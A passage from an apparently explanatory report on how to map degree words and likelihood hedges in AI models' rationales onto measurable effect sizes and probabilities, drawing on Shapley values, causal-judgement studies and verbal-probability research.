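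Hong and Roth also asked participants to explain their predictions, and one explanation shows a reader unsure how to apply a qualified statement. The model had said that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed one of the conditions, and the participant wrote that they were not sure whether the model would still give that answer. That was a fair response to a conditional statement, but the form required a yes or no. It also asked for a confidence rating, and a tester could recover some of the doubt by treating each rating as a rough probability.

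To find out what the qualifying words contribute, a tester could give one group of observers the original rationales and another group the same rationales with every "partly", "mainly" and "may" removed. The observers would have to predict rates, such as 60 runs out of 100, because a choice between two options hides most of the difference. If both groups did equally well, either the words were uninformative or the observers did not know how to use them. To tell which, the tester would need a third group that had the original rationales and a written mapping from words to rates.

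## Giving effect sizes to "partly", "mainly" and similar words

Anyone writing a mapping for degree words first has to decide what kind of quantity the words describe. In the running example, "mainly because of her experience" could mean that experience mattered more than any other factor, that it accounted for most of the preference, that removing it would lower the rate a great deal, or that it would have been enough on its own. Each reading requires a different calculation, and the last also requires extra edits.

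### Four readings of a degree word

On the *rank* reading, "mainly" marks the factor with the largest measured effect. On the *share* reading, it marks a factor that accounts for more than half of the joint drop, the drop when the tester removes all the named factors together. On the *size* reading, removing the factor has to lower the rate by some minimum number of points, regardless of the other factors' effects. On the *sufficiency* reading, the model should still prefer candidate A in most runs when this is the only named factor left, and should stop doing so when the tester removes it as well.

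| Reading | Experience | Certificate | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | First | Second | Third |
| Share of the joint drop | 71% (15 of 21 runs) | 24% (5 of 21) | 5% (1 of 21) |
| Size of the drop | 50 points | 17 points | 3 points |
| Rate with this factor alone | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Removing all three factors reduced candidate A's total by 21 runs, and the shares are fractions of those 21. The last row is calculated, because the tester has not removed the factors in pairs. It assumes that the effects add up in every combination, so that removing the certificate and the references together would lower the rate by 20 points. With all three factors removed, the rate is 10%.

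The rationale's wording fits the results on every reading. Experience ranks first and accounts for well over half of the joint drop. Removing it lowers the rate by 50 points, and it would have kept candidate A ahead without the other two factors. "Partly" also fits the certificate, which ranks second, accounts for about a quarter of the joint drop and could not have kept candidate A ahead alone.

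The readings give different results for other sets of effects. The next table applies "mainly" to the first factor in each set, again starting from a rate of 80% and assuming that effects are additive. The minimum size is 30 points, the threshold in CHIVE's claims.

| Effects in points | Largest effect? | Over half of the joint drop? | At least 30 points? | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 17, 3 | Yes | Yes (71%) | Yes | Yes |
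| 30, 25, 20 | Yes | No (40%) | Yes | No |
| 9, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes (90%) | No | No |
| 6, 5, 4 | Yes | No (40%) | No | No |

All four rows satisfy the rank reading, so it is the easiest for a rationale to meet. The third row satisfies the share reading, even though removing the factor in that row changes the outcome in fewer than one run in ten.

The exact wording often points to one reading. "The main reason" seems to be about rank, "largely" and "mostly" about share, and "slightly" and "strongly" about size. "Her experience alone would have justified the choice" is about sufficiency. "Mainly" is harder to place because it fits both rank and share.

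Confusing rank with size can make a correct statement look contradictory. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system in which several language models write and correct accounts of another program's predictions. One account named the job of a student's father as the most influential factor and added that it "slightly boosted the likelihood of passing". A model assigned to improve the text's flow recommended deleting "slightly", the only word that indicated the size of the effect, on the grounds that it contradicted "most influential". But both can be true if "most influential" describes rank and "slightly" describes size, as in the row with effects of 9, 1 and 0 points.

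### Where shares break down

Shares seem close to the ordinary meaning of "mainly" and "partly", but the tester has to choose the total they are shares of. In the running example, the four single drops add up to 110 points, including 40 from swapping the order of the applications. Experience accounts for only 45% of that total, so "mainly" fails. However, no joint edit could produce a 110-point drop, because a rate that starts at 80% can fall by at most 80 points. If the tester uses 80 points as the total, experience accounts for 63% and "mainly" passes.

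A factor's share of the joint drop can also exceed 100% when another factor works against the answer. Suppose that removing a candidate's certificate lowers the rate by 20 points, removing a gap in her employment raises it by 15, and removing both lowers it by 5. The certificate's share of the joint drop is then 400%.

Redundant factors are the hardest case. Another application might include two references, either of which is enough. The model prefers the candidate in 80% of runs if she has one or both references, and in 20% if she has neither. Removing either reference alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the rate by 60 percentage points.

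The *Shapley value* offers a way to divide the 60 points. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players achieves together. To apply it here, start with the application stripped of all the named factors, put them back one at a time and record how much the rate rises with each. A factor's Shapley value is its average rise over every possible order. If *v*(*S*) is the rate when only the factors in the set *S* are present, and there are *n* factors in all, the value of factor *i* is

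*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*))

with the sum running over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*.

Two references can be restored in two orders. If the first reference is restored before the other, the rate rises from 20% to 80%, a gain of 60 points. If it is restored second, it adds nothing because the rate is already 80%. Its Shapley value is the average of these gains, 30 points. The other reference also gets 30, and the two values sum to the joint drop of 60, as Shapley values always do. So "partly because of the first reference" fails the single-removal test, although this calculation gives the reference half of the effect. Where effects add up in every combination, Shapley values equal the single drops, so the shares in the running example would not change.

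The averaging hides a difference that matters for prediction. Suppose the rate is now 80% with both references and 20% otherwise. Each reference again has a Shapley value of 30 points, but removing either one now lowers the rate by the full 60. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) calls a structure *disjunctive* if any one of the causes is enough for the outcome and *conjunctive* if the outcome requires all of them. A reader who takes "partly" to mean a Shapley value of 30 cannot tell whether removing one reference will lower the rate by 0 points or 60. The tester would have to measure the Shapley value itself, and calculating it exactly requires the rate for every combination of factors, which means 8 versions of the application for three factors and 1,024 for ten.

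"Partly" can also have a more literal meaning in the redundant case. Zhang and colleagues set out Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation, on which a set of events caused an outcome if changing the whole set would have prevented it, perhaps with some other events held as they actually were, and no smaller part of the set meets that condition. Suppose the outcome is that the model prefers the candidate in most runs, and either reference is enough to produce it. Neither reference is a cause by itself, because removing it leaves the outcome in place. The pair is a cause, and the first reference is part of that cause.

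### Whether causes can have shares at all

In 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to dividing up causes in the debate over how much genes and environment each contribute to a person's traits. He argued that if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid, but no such count exists if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar distinction in 1988. Asking how much each cause contributed makes sense when their effects add up, as forces do in Newtonian mechanics. When the causes interact, it may still make sense to ask which of them made a difference.

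As far as the tester's edits show, the running example is like Lewontin's case in which both men lay bricks. The case in which the candidate needs both references is like the one in which one man mixes mortar and the other lays bricks. Shapley's formula still returns an answer there, just as it would credit each of those men with half the wall, but the half comes from the rule for averaging over orders and does not measure what either man did. A tester can use such a share as a convention for giving credit, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast of what a single removal will do.

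How much a cause explains also depends on what the tester compares it with. Robert Northcott argues that measures of "degree of explanation" should include this choice of contrast. Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* holds more generally that causal claims are sensitive to context, and quotes J. L. Mackie describing causes and effects as differences within a range of cases. For example, "mainly because of her experience" could be right if the tester deletes candidate A's ten years of experience but wrong if the tester cuts them to two. A mapping from "mainly" to a number of points must therefore also specify the kind of edit.

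### How people grade causes

Language models learn their causal vocabulary from human writing, so evidence about how people grade causes should help set the numbers. *CLEVRER-Humans* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected such evidence by showing people short computer-generated videos of objects colliding and asking how responsible one event was for another. The five answers were "not responsible at all", "a bit responsible", "moderately responsible", "quite responsible" and "extremely responsible". The average score across the 23,032 labelled pairs of events was only 1.70 out of 5, because most pairs had no causal connection.

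The researchers also needed a yes-or-no version, so they counted scores of 4 and above as causal. When they asked participants where they would draw the line, the average answer was 3.6, between "moderately" and "quite" responsible. People can therefore consider an event moderately responsible for another but answer no when asked whether it was the cause. Similarly, if a judge has to decide whether a rationale presents a factor as an influence, a strict judge could answer no to "partly because of her certificate", even though the phrase claims that the certificate had an effect.

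Mao and colleagues also compared the human labels with a removal test on 50 videos. The test deletes the objects involved in the first event from the simulation, except any that also take part in the second, and checks whether the second event still happens. The test labelled as causal 54% of the event pairs that people did, and people labelled as causal 61% of the pairs that the test did. Deleting an object is crude because it also removes everything else the object did. Still, the low agreement suggests that a model could use causal words exactly as people do and fail many removal tests.

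One likely reason is that people's causal judgements depend on more than what would have happened otherwise. Research summarised by Zhang and colleagues shows that people give more causal weight to abnormal events than to normal ones, and more to actions than to failures to act. They also tend to pick later events over earlier ones. Suppose that every applicant has a degree but only candidate A has won a prize, and that removing either from her application lowers the rate by 30 points. A human recruiter would probably say that A got the job "mainly because of the prize". If a model has picked up the same habit, its "mainly" will partly reflect how unusual a factor is, which a counterfactual edit does not measure.

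Research on causal verbs shows how the choice of one word can limit the meaning of another. In *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, Beller and Gerstenberg (2025) built a computer model of how people use "caused", "enabled", "affected" and "made no difference". It simulates what would have happened under various changes and derives several tests from the results. The documentation of Linglib, which includes a formal version of the model, lists three: whether the outcome depended on the candidate cause, whether the cause affected how the outcome came about, and whether it was sufficient. Combinations of these tests define the verbs. "Caused" applies to the fewest situations, "enabled" to more and "affected" to the most, and whenever "caused" is true, the other two are true as well. A second part of the model picks the most informative verb that is true.

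A listener who hears "affected" can infer from that choice that "caused" was probably too strong, even though "affected" does not rule it out. "Partly" may have an upper limit for the same reason, since a writer who could truthfully have written "mainly" would normally have done so. If so, the effect size to assign to "partly" depends on which other words the model tends to use. A model that never writes "mainly" may use "partly" for large effects too.

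The listener's expectations also matter. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) treats statements such as "A causes B" as generalisations over individual cases, and proposes that what they convey depends on how common the listener expects such cases to be. Degree words could work similarly. An effect of 17 points may be large for a one-line certificate in a long application, but would be smaller than expected for ten years of experience.

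In 1959 the psychologist Norman Cliff proposed that degree adverbs act as multipliers, so that "slightly bad" shrinks the value people attach to "bad" and "extremely bad" enlarges it. His idea suggests treating "slightly" as a fraction of some base value, but a rationale rarely supplies the base. In "slightly important" the base is the value of "important", but a phrase like "slightly because of her certificate" has no base. Research on health and science headlines is closer to causal claims. Rachel Adams and colleagues reported in 2017 that readers took "makes" and "increases" to be more causal than "can increase", and "can increase" to be more causal than "might cause" or "linked to". Readers did not consistently distinguish "might cause" from "linked to", although the first hedges a causal claim and the second makes none.

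None of these studies asked people what drop in a rate "partly" or "mainly" implies. Psychologists have many times asked people what percentage "likely" and similar words imply. For degree words, the evidence supports an approximate order and some upper limits, but the exact numbers rest mostly on judgement.

### Turning measured effects into words

Some researchers work in the opposite direction and write sentences from measured effects. Because they know the numbers behind each sentence, their work shows what information the wording preserves.

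Much of this work uses SHAP, a popular tool that estimates a Shapley value for each feature behind a prediction. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, gave language models tables of these values and asked for a readable account of the four most important features. A small statistical model had made the predictions, such as whether a football team would win the Man of the Match award. Another language model then extracted four things from each account for every feature: its rank, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction), its "value", and any assumption about why it mattered.

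The "value" is the feature's own value, such as two goals scored, not the size of its effect. The method can therefore detect when an account wrongly ranks goals second instead of first, or describes a helpful feature as harmful, but not when it uses "significantly" for a tiny effect. A tester could extract rank and sign from rationales in almost the same way, but would have to add effect size.

The extraction was fairly reliable in a small check. It flagged all 60 accounts that the researchers had based on scrambled tables. It also flagged 8 of 60 accounts written by people, and 7 of those contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to give a rank or sign. Rank was harder to convey than sign. Across four language models and repeated runs, the extracted sign was correct for 96% to almost 100% of features, while the extracted rank was correct for only 82% to 98%. Swapping two features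 counts as two errors, which lowers the rank figures somewhat.

Another result is a reason for caution about rationales in general. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs in the tables they gave the language models, which were supposed to report the reversed signs. Between 15% and 31% of the signs in the models' accounts matched the original table instead. The researchers suggest that the models replaced claims that made no sense, such as that scoring goals lowers a team's chances, with more plausible ones. A model explaining its own answer usually has no such table, so its degree words may follow common sense even more closely.

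He and Martens started with 100 accounts of this kind and had language models revise them. Their examples show how degree words can obscure the ranking of features. One account listed the four features in the correct order but began the sentence about the last with "most critically", and the model reading it ranked that feature second. In another, ball possession "slightly" improved a team's odds, its attempts on goal gave a "minor" boost, and its fouls "hurt their chances", with no degree word. The table ranked possession second, attempts third and fouls fourth, but a reader couldn't infer that order from those words.

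Five language models read an ambiguous account of this sort and did not all extract the same ranks. He and Martens resolved such disagreements by majority vote, which generally improved the results. Voting is reasonable when one model has misread the account. But when the wording leaves the order open, a vote only selects the most common reading, and a tester would do better to record the disagreement. Revision removed the ambiguity from some accounts by adding phrases such as "the second most impactful factor", which specify the rank but not the effect size.

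Making the text more fluent sometimes made it less accurate. When He and Martens used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role in the system, including an editor for coherence, rank accuracy fell from about 91% to 86% over two rounds. For instance, the editor would suggest grouping similar features together, which changed the order of importance. The simplest version, which had no editor, raised rank accuracy to 99%.

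In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether sentences based on measured effects help an observer predict a model's behaviour. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A method called MExGen altered parts of each passage and ranked them by how much the answer depended on them. A fixed template then produced an explanation consisting of the words "The model mainly relies on" and the top-ranked sentence, quoted in full. The observer, GPT-5-mini, predicted the same model's answer to another question about the passage, first without the explanation and then with it.

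In this template, "mainly" indicates rank. It is used whether the top sentence accounts for nearly all of the effect or is barely ahead of the next. When the researchers included the top three sentences instead of one, "mainly relies on" covered all three. The word therefore can't be taken to mean more than half of the effect.

Across 1,204 pairs of questions, the template increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the model. When Hong and Roth had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the same evidence as one fluent sentence, the gain was only 1.7 to 2.4 points. With DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, the gains for one of the three models were smaller, at 3.9 points for the template and 0.6 for the rewrites.

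"Mainly" cannot explain the difference. The template used the word every time, so it could not help an observer tell one case from another. The rewrites also paraphrased the evidence instead of quoting it, so they differed from the template in much more than one word. The quoted sentence did carry information. For the model with the gain of 16.9 points, a randomly chosen sentence in the same template gave a gain of only about 4.5 points.

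The instructions for the rewrites suggested the phrase "The model appears to rely on", and the published examples use it. So "appears to", which expresses doubt, replaced "mainly", which expresses degree, although the underlying scores were the same. A reader who filled in the slots from both versions would record a strong claim from the original and an uncertain claim of unknown strength from the rewrite.

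### A sample mapping

The ranges proposed in the table below are judgements informed by the evidence above, and no experiment has established them. The table defines each word primarily by effect size, because a single edit can test it and an employer who reads "mainly" expects a substantial effect. Rank is only an extra condition.

The second column gives the effect as a percentage of the *available change*, the furthest the rate could move in the claimed direction. This is the starting rate for a factor that favoured the answer, and 100% minus the starting rate for a factor that counted against it. The third column gives the same effect in percentage points, for a favourable factor and a starting rate of 80%.

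| Wording | Share of available change | Drop in points from 80% | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "entirely", "solely" | 85–100% | 68–80 | Every other effect is negligible |
| "mainly", "primarily", "largely" | 40–90% | 32–72 | Largest effect of all factors tested |
| "because of", with no degree word | 20–100% | 16–80 | None |
| "partly", "in part" | 10–50% | 8–40 | Some other factor also has an effect |
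| "played a role", "was a factor" | 5–60% | 4–48 | None |
| "slightly", "a little" | 2–15% | 2–12 | None |

Each range should contain the true effect for about four in five claims with that wording. The true effect is the one we would measure with an unlimited number of runs. With 30 runs of each version, the measured effect can easily differ from the true effect by 20 points, so a forecast of the measured effect has to be wider than the range in the table.

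In the running example, experience (50 points) and the certificate (17) fall inside their ranges. Experience also meets the extra condition, since even the order of the applications had a smaller effect. The references, at 3 points, fall just below the range for "played a role", but the claim was only that they "may have" played one. If the three effects had been 6, 5 and 4 points, experience would have fallen far below the range for "mainly", even though the order was correct.

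The ranges for "mainly" and "partly" overlap between 32 and 40 points because either word seems acceptable there. "Partly" has an upper limit of 50% on the idea that a stronger word was available for anything larger. The row for a bare "because of" is the easiest to dispute. Some readers will take it to mean the whole reason and want a higher minimum, while others will accept any effect clearly above zero.

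The ranges apply to removing one factor while everything else stays in place, so a tester who suspects that factors overlap needs a separate rule. One option is to remove the overlapping factors together, divide the joint drop among them by Shapley's method and compare each share with the table. If removing both references causes a 60-point drop, each reference gets 30 points, within the range for "partly", whether the candidate needed one of them or both. Removing one reference at a time would give each 0 points if the candidate needed only one, or 60 if the candidate needed both, and both results are outside the range. The tester has to choose the method before running the edits because the verdict depends on it.

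## What people mean by "likely" and "possible"

In the running example, the model wrote that candidate A's references "may have played a role". The sample mapping gives a range of effects for "played a role", but making a forecast also requires a probability for "may". Since at least the 1960s, researchers have asked students, doctors, auditors and others what percentage they attach to "likely", "possible" and dozens of similar expressions.

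### Average readings

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average percentages that people in 20 studies assigned to 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. Although the studies used different questions and instructions, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

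Mosteller and Youtz also proposed that adding a word like "very" or a negation such as "not" or "un-" halves an expression's distance from the relevant end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means 85%, because the distance from 100% falls from 30 points to 15. "Unlikely" is half as far from zero as "likely", at 35%, and "very unlikely" is at about 18%.

An average could depend on how the researcher asks the question. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz tested this in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) by asking 115 psychology students about 18 expressions in three ways. The students gave the best single number for each expression, gave the range of numbers it could cover, and picked the expressions that suited each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. The three methods gave very similar results for the group, and "probable" turned out to mean the same as "likely".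 But individual students' numbers for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), the most recent synthesis, is a meta-analysis of 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018. It pools results for 35 expressions, each with figures from at least four samples. The averages ran from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%. For 29 of the 35 expressions, however, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. The pooled figure for such a word is an average over groups who read it differently, so it may not match how a new group reads it.

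Medical studies show the same mix of agreement and disagreement. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller asked doctors, medical students and other professionals how probable a symptom was when a colleague described it with each of 12 expressions. The three groups gave almost the same median answers. The researchers could compare the averages for seven expressions with those from an earlier study, and found the same order but different numbers. A review of clinical studies puts "likely" at 70% (range 60% to 80%) and "possible" at 40% (range 30% to 60%).

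"Possible" may be hard to interpret partly because people often use it for something other than a level of probability. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova described laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and asked people which durations were "certain" and which were "possible". People chose low values for "certain" and high or maximal ones for "possible", even though a battery was unlikely to last that long. So if a model writes that removing the experience "could possibly" lower the rate by 50 points, it may be giving the largest drop worth considering. A reader who takes the sentence to mean a 40% chance of a 50-point drop has probably misread it.

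### A number, a range or a membership function

The simplest mapping assigns each likelihood word a single number, such as 70% for "likely". A single number is easy to score, but if a writer uses "likely" for one claim they think is 60% probable and another they think is 80% probable, both become 70%. A range, such as 60% to 80%, keeps some of the word's vagueness, but it makes 61% and 70% equally good examples of "likely" and rules out 59% altogether.

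A *membership function* avoids the sharp edges by rating how well each probability fits the word, from 0 (no fit) to 1 (a perfect example), much as Lakoff did with men's heights and "tall". Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues worked out such functions for individual people in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (1986). Each participant saw two wheels of chance with coloured sectors of different sizes and said which wheel a word described better and by how much. Later experiments showed that asking people directly how well a word fits each probability gives much the same function with less effort.

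If *μ*(*p*) is the fit between a word and the probability *p*, the average of the probabilities, weighted by how well they fit, is

*W* = ∫ *p* *μ*(*p*) d*p* / ∫ *μ*(*p*) d*p*

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Suppose that for one reader "likely" begins to fit at 55%, fits perfectly at 70% and stops fitting at 90%, with straight lines in between. Then *W* is about 72%. The function also yields a range once someone decides how good a fit to require. If a probability needs a fit of at least 0.5, this reader's "likely" covers 62.5% to 80%.

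Like Lakoff's degrees, these values are not probabilities. A fit of 0.5 at 80% means that 80% is a middling example of "likely", not that there was a 50% chance the writer meant 80%. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, argue that an unspecified probability is different from one that somebody has specified as a distribution. Scoring a claim requires giving up some of this vagueness. For a single claim that either holds or fails, a tester can use *W* as the probability, but this is a convention, so the written mapping should state it.

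A single number for a word leaves out the width and shape of its function. When Wallsten and colleagues asked participants for the lowest and highest probability that each word could represent, the median range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" but more than 50 for "possible". People's functions for the same word also differ in shape. In a later experiment, 67% of the functions for "unlikely" peaked above zero, so a probability could be too low to count as "unlikely". Another 25% fell steadily from zero, so for those people a 1% probability fit the word almost perfectly.

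Membership functions also predict behaviour outside the task that produced them. In one test, participants decided as fast as they could which of two expressions meant the higher probability. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that a model that included the functions predicted reaction times 70% better than the same model without them. In another test, some participants described chances in words and others used the descriptions to bid for lotteries. In about half the cases, the describer's word fit the intended probability perfectly according to the bidder's own function, or fit it better than any other word that describer had used. That is impressive given the range of vocabulary, but about half the words were still not the best ones for the person reading them.

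### How much people differ

People use different words for the same probability. When Budescu and colleagues asked 20 people to describe 11 probabilities shown on wheels of chance, they got 111 different phrases. Budescu and Wallsten's survey of the field cites several studies showing that the numbers people give for a word vary much less within one person over time than between people. A mapping from words to numbers made for one writer should therefore work better for that writer than an average over many. People agree most on words near the ends of the scale and on phrases like "even odds", and least on the words in between, which are the ones that tend to appear in rationales.

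The largest public collection of such judgements comes from an online quiz. Kucharski reports more than 5,000 participants and 150,000 judgements in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. According to his *CAPphrase*, each person first saw 10 pairs of phrases and picked the phrase in each pair that conveyed the higher probability. They then gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases in random order. One pair appeared twice, at the start and the end, to check whether people contradicted themselves.

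"Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of percentages, although British intelligence analysts officially use it to mean 40% to 50%. Participants split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. More than half of the percentages were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5, so a mapping that distinguishes 70% from 73% is more exact than most people's answers. Age and country made little difference. Americans' figures, for example, were about 1.03 times those of British participants.

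Anyone could take the quiz, so the participants selected themselves. People who enjoy a quiz about probability words have probably thought about them more than most, and a large sample does not correct for that. Kucharski also removed answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average, to reduce the influence of misreadings such as confusing "highly likely" with "highly unlikely". That makes sense for estimating what a phrase means to careful readers, but hurried readers of a rationale will make the same mistakes.

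Most people are unaware of how widely others' interpretations of these phrases differ from their own. Brun and Teigen (1988), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would include 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average the ranges included less than 65%. In 1994, researchers asked auditors the same question about 23 phrases, and their ranges included 56%. So a tester who finds it obvious that "likely" means at least 70% should not trust that feeling. Asking ten colleagues takes little time and measures the disagreement directly.

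### Base rates, alternatives and severity

The same person may also read a word differently in different contexts. Background frequency, or *base rate*, has one of the clearest effects. In an experiment by Wallsten and colleagues, people gave "probable" a higher number when it described snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. Across nine expressions, the numbers people gave averaged more than 11 percentage points higher for common events than for rare ones. The difference was larger for words like "likely" and "possible" than for words like "improbable".

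Some factors affect hiring decisions far more often than others, so a reader who sees "her experience possibly influenced the choice" will tend to assign a higher probability than one who sees "the font of her application possibly influenced the choice". The hedge is the same in both sentences, and the difference comes from the reader's own beliefs about hiring. If the aim is to test what the rationale contributes, the mapping from words to probabilities should give "possibly" the same number in both. Otherwise the test counts the reader's prior knowledge as part of the rationale's contribution.

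The number of alternatives has a similar effect. When an event was one of two possible outcomes, the "even chance" function tended to peak at 50%, but when it was one of four, the peak moved to 25%. Budescu and Wallsten conclude that people judge words against a neutral point of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of outcomes. This applies to only some claims about causes. Only one factor can be the main reason, barring ties, so if there are five candidates, some readers may accept "probably the main reason" at 40%. But any number of factors can have played a role, so for "probably played a role" the only outcomes are that the factor did or did not, and the neutral point should stay at 50%.

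Studies disagree about how the severity of an outcome affects the probability people read into a phrase. Weber and Hilton found in 1990 that people assigned higher probabilities to a phrase when it described a more serious medical outcome. Merz and colleagues found that people assigned lower probabilities to some expressions when the outcome was more severe, and a study of cancer patients found no difference between the probabilities assigned to death and to illness as side effects of a transfusion. Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, so the effects of severity and base rates are hard to separate. Politeness may also contribute, because a listener who expects a doctor to soften bad news may adjust the probability upwards. An accusation of discrimination is bad news for an employer, so "age may have played a role" could prompt a similar adjustment, though none of these experiments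 tested causal claims like this one.

Writers and readers also differ systematically. In two experiments, people who received a phrase placed it closer to 50% than the person who had chosen it did, whether they gave a number or a membership function. A mapping based on readers' judgements will therefore understate how far from 50% the writer meant to be. A tester checking whether an employer would be misled still needs the employer's reading, but one checking whether the writer used the words consistently needs numbers that fit the writer.

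### Whether the wording points towards the claim or away from it

"There is a small chance that her references mattered" and "it is unlikely that her references mattered" may express the same probability, but the first directs attention to the possibility that they mattered and the second to the possibility that they did not. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this difference *directionality*.

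One way to test whether a phrase points toward an event or away from it is to have people complete a sentence that ends in "because". After "it is possible that she will win, because", nearly everyone gives a reason why she might win, such as her skill. After "it is uncertain whether she will win, because", they give reasons why she might lose. Another test is to add "very", which raises the probability conveyed by "likely" but lowers the probability conveyed by "unlikely". A few phrases point both ways. "A small probability" points toward the event but also emphasises how improbable it is, and moving the adjective, as in "the probability is small", may make the phrase point away from the event.

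Directionality can change decisions even when the implied probability is the same. In a 1999 experiment, Teigen and Brun described a woman considering a new migraine treatment. Almost all participants advised her to try it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". Other people had judged that both phrases meant a probability of about 30% to 35%. Of the participants who saw a number instead, 58% recommended the treatment.

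The two sentences about the references make the same forecast, so a scoring rule that receives only the probability will rightly treat them alike. But tests that record whether a rationale mentions a factor, such as Matton and colleagues' measure, could treat them very differently. A judge would probably count "there is a small chance that her references mattered" as naming an influence and "it is unlikely that her references mattered" as denying one. Similarly, an employer might look into the references after reading the first sentence but not the second. A reader who fills in the slots should therefore keep the original wording beside the number.

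People also tend to disagree more about the meaning of words that point away from a claim. In the experiment on word lists described below, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but 13 points for "likely" and "very likely".

### Official word lists

Several organisations have tried to remove the ambiguity by publishing lists that assign each word a fixed range of probabilities, but the lists give different ranges for "likely".

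| Organisation | What "likely" means |
|---|---|
| US National Weather Service, rules of 1984 for rain forecasts | 60% or 70% |
| US intelligence agencies, Intelligence Community Directive 203 | 55–80% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | More than 66% |

Even people who use a list of defined probability words at work may not apply it elsewhere. The Weather Service's rules reserve "chance" for a 30% to 50% probability of rain. When Wallsten and colleagues asked weather forecasters about other subjects, the forecasters gave "chance" an average of 39% for a footballer's twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, but 18% for life-threatening effects from a flu injection. Wallsten and Budescu take this as strong evidence that nobody can set the meanings of such words by rule.

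Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether readers follow an official list that gives a probability range for each word. They gave 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the sentences, a second could click on a link to the list, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the word, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the word. Everyone gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the report's writers had in mind.

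The researchers compared each person's range, from *L*₁ to *U*₁, with the official range, from *L*₂ to *U*₂:

overlap = [min(*U*₁, *U*₂) − max(*L*₁, *L*₂)] / [max(*U*₁, *U*₂) − min(*L*₁, *L*₂)]

For example, a reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, when the official range is 5% to 20%. The two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%. The average overlap was 32% without the list, 39% with the link, 40% with the mouse-over and 66% with the brackets. Fewer than half of the people who had the link or the mouse-over used it even once.

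The measure is strict, because someone who reads "likely" as 60% to 75% scores only 60%, even though that range lies entirely within the official 55% to 80%. People's best estimates of what the authors meant give a more favourable picture. Without any list, 59% of these estimates fell inside the official range, and with the official numbers in brackets, 82% did.

In 2021, another experiment compared words from such a list, the corresponding numbers, and both together. Readers' interpretations matched the list better when they saw numbers, but adding the words to the numbers didn't help further. This is evidence against using such lists to communicate with readers. A written mapping is more useful to a tester who applies it to a rationale, because nobody else has to remember it. It makes the tester's reading consistent and open to criticism, but it can't ensure that the writer meant the same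 thing.

A list can also be based on how people ordinarily read the words instead of on a committee's decision. Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people for the lowest, best and highest probability for each of the seven expressions on the intelligence list, shown without a surrounding sentence. They turned each person's three numbers into a triangular membership function and averaged the functions for each expression. The boundary between two neighbouring expressions is the probability at which their average functions cross, because both fit equally well there. People's readings of "roughly even chance" matched the official list closely, but their readings of "likely" and "unlikely" matched it less well.

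The seven expressions don't include "may", "might" or "possibly", the words a rationale is most likely to use for a doubtful factor. The IPCC's reports also repeatedly use "can" and "could" without defining them. A tester who adopts one of these lists will still have to assign numbers to the most common hedges.

### From future events to past causes

Much of this research concerns future events, such as rain, side effects or winning a match, whereas a rationale makes a claim about the cause of an answer that already exists. Being about the past is probably not a serious obstacle by itself. The twisted ankle was already either sprained or broken, and people had no trouble interpreting "chance". Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick also had 21 people use likelihood words to express their confidence in statements about geography, population and history, which were already true or false.

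In that experiment, the researchers also converted each person's words into numbers using that person's own membership functions, and compared the numbers with how often the statements were true. Excluding the middle of the scale, people were more overconfident in words than in the percentages they gave in a separate session. So although human norms can show what "likely" conveys, they don't show how often a claim containing it will be true.

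It is also harder to tell whether a causal claim was right than whether it rained. Budescu and Wallsten point out that a precise probability of a vague event is meaningless, as in a 70% chance that noon will be "warm". "Her references played a role" is similarly vague until someone defines what counts as a role. The reader therefore has to apply the degree mapping before assigning a probability. In the running example, "played a role" starts at an effect of 4 points, so "may" can be read as the probability that the true effect is at least that large. A different threshold would define a different event, and the correct probability could change.

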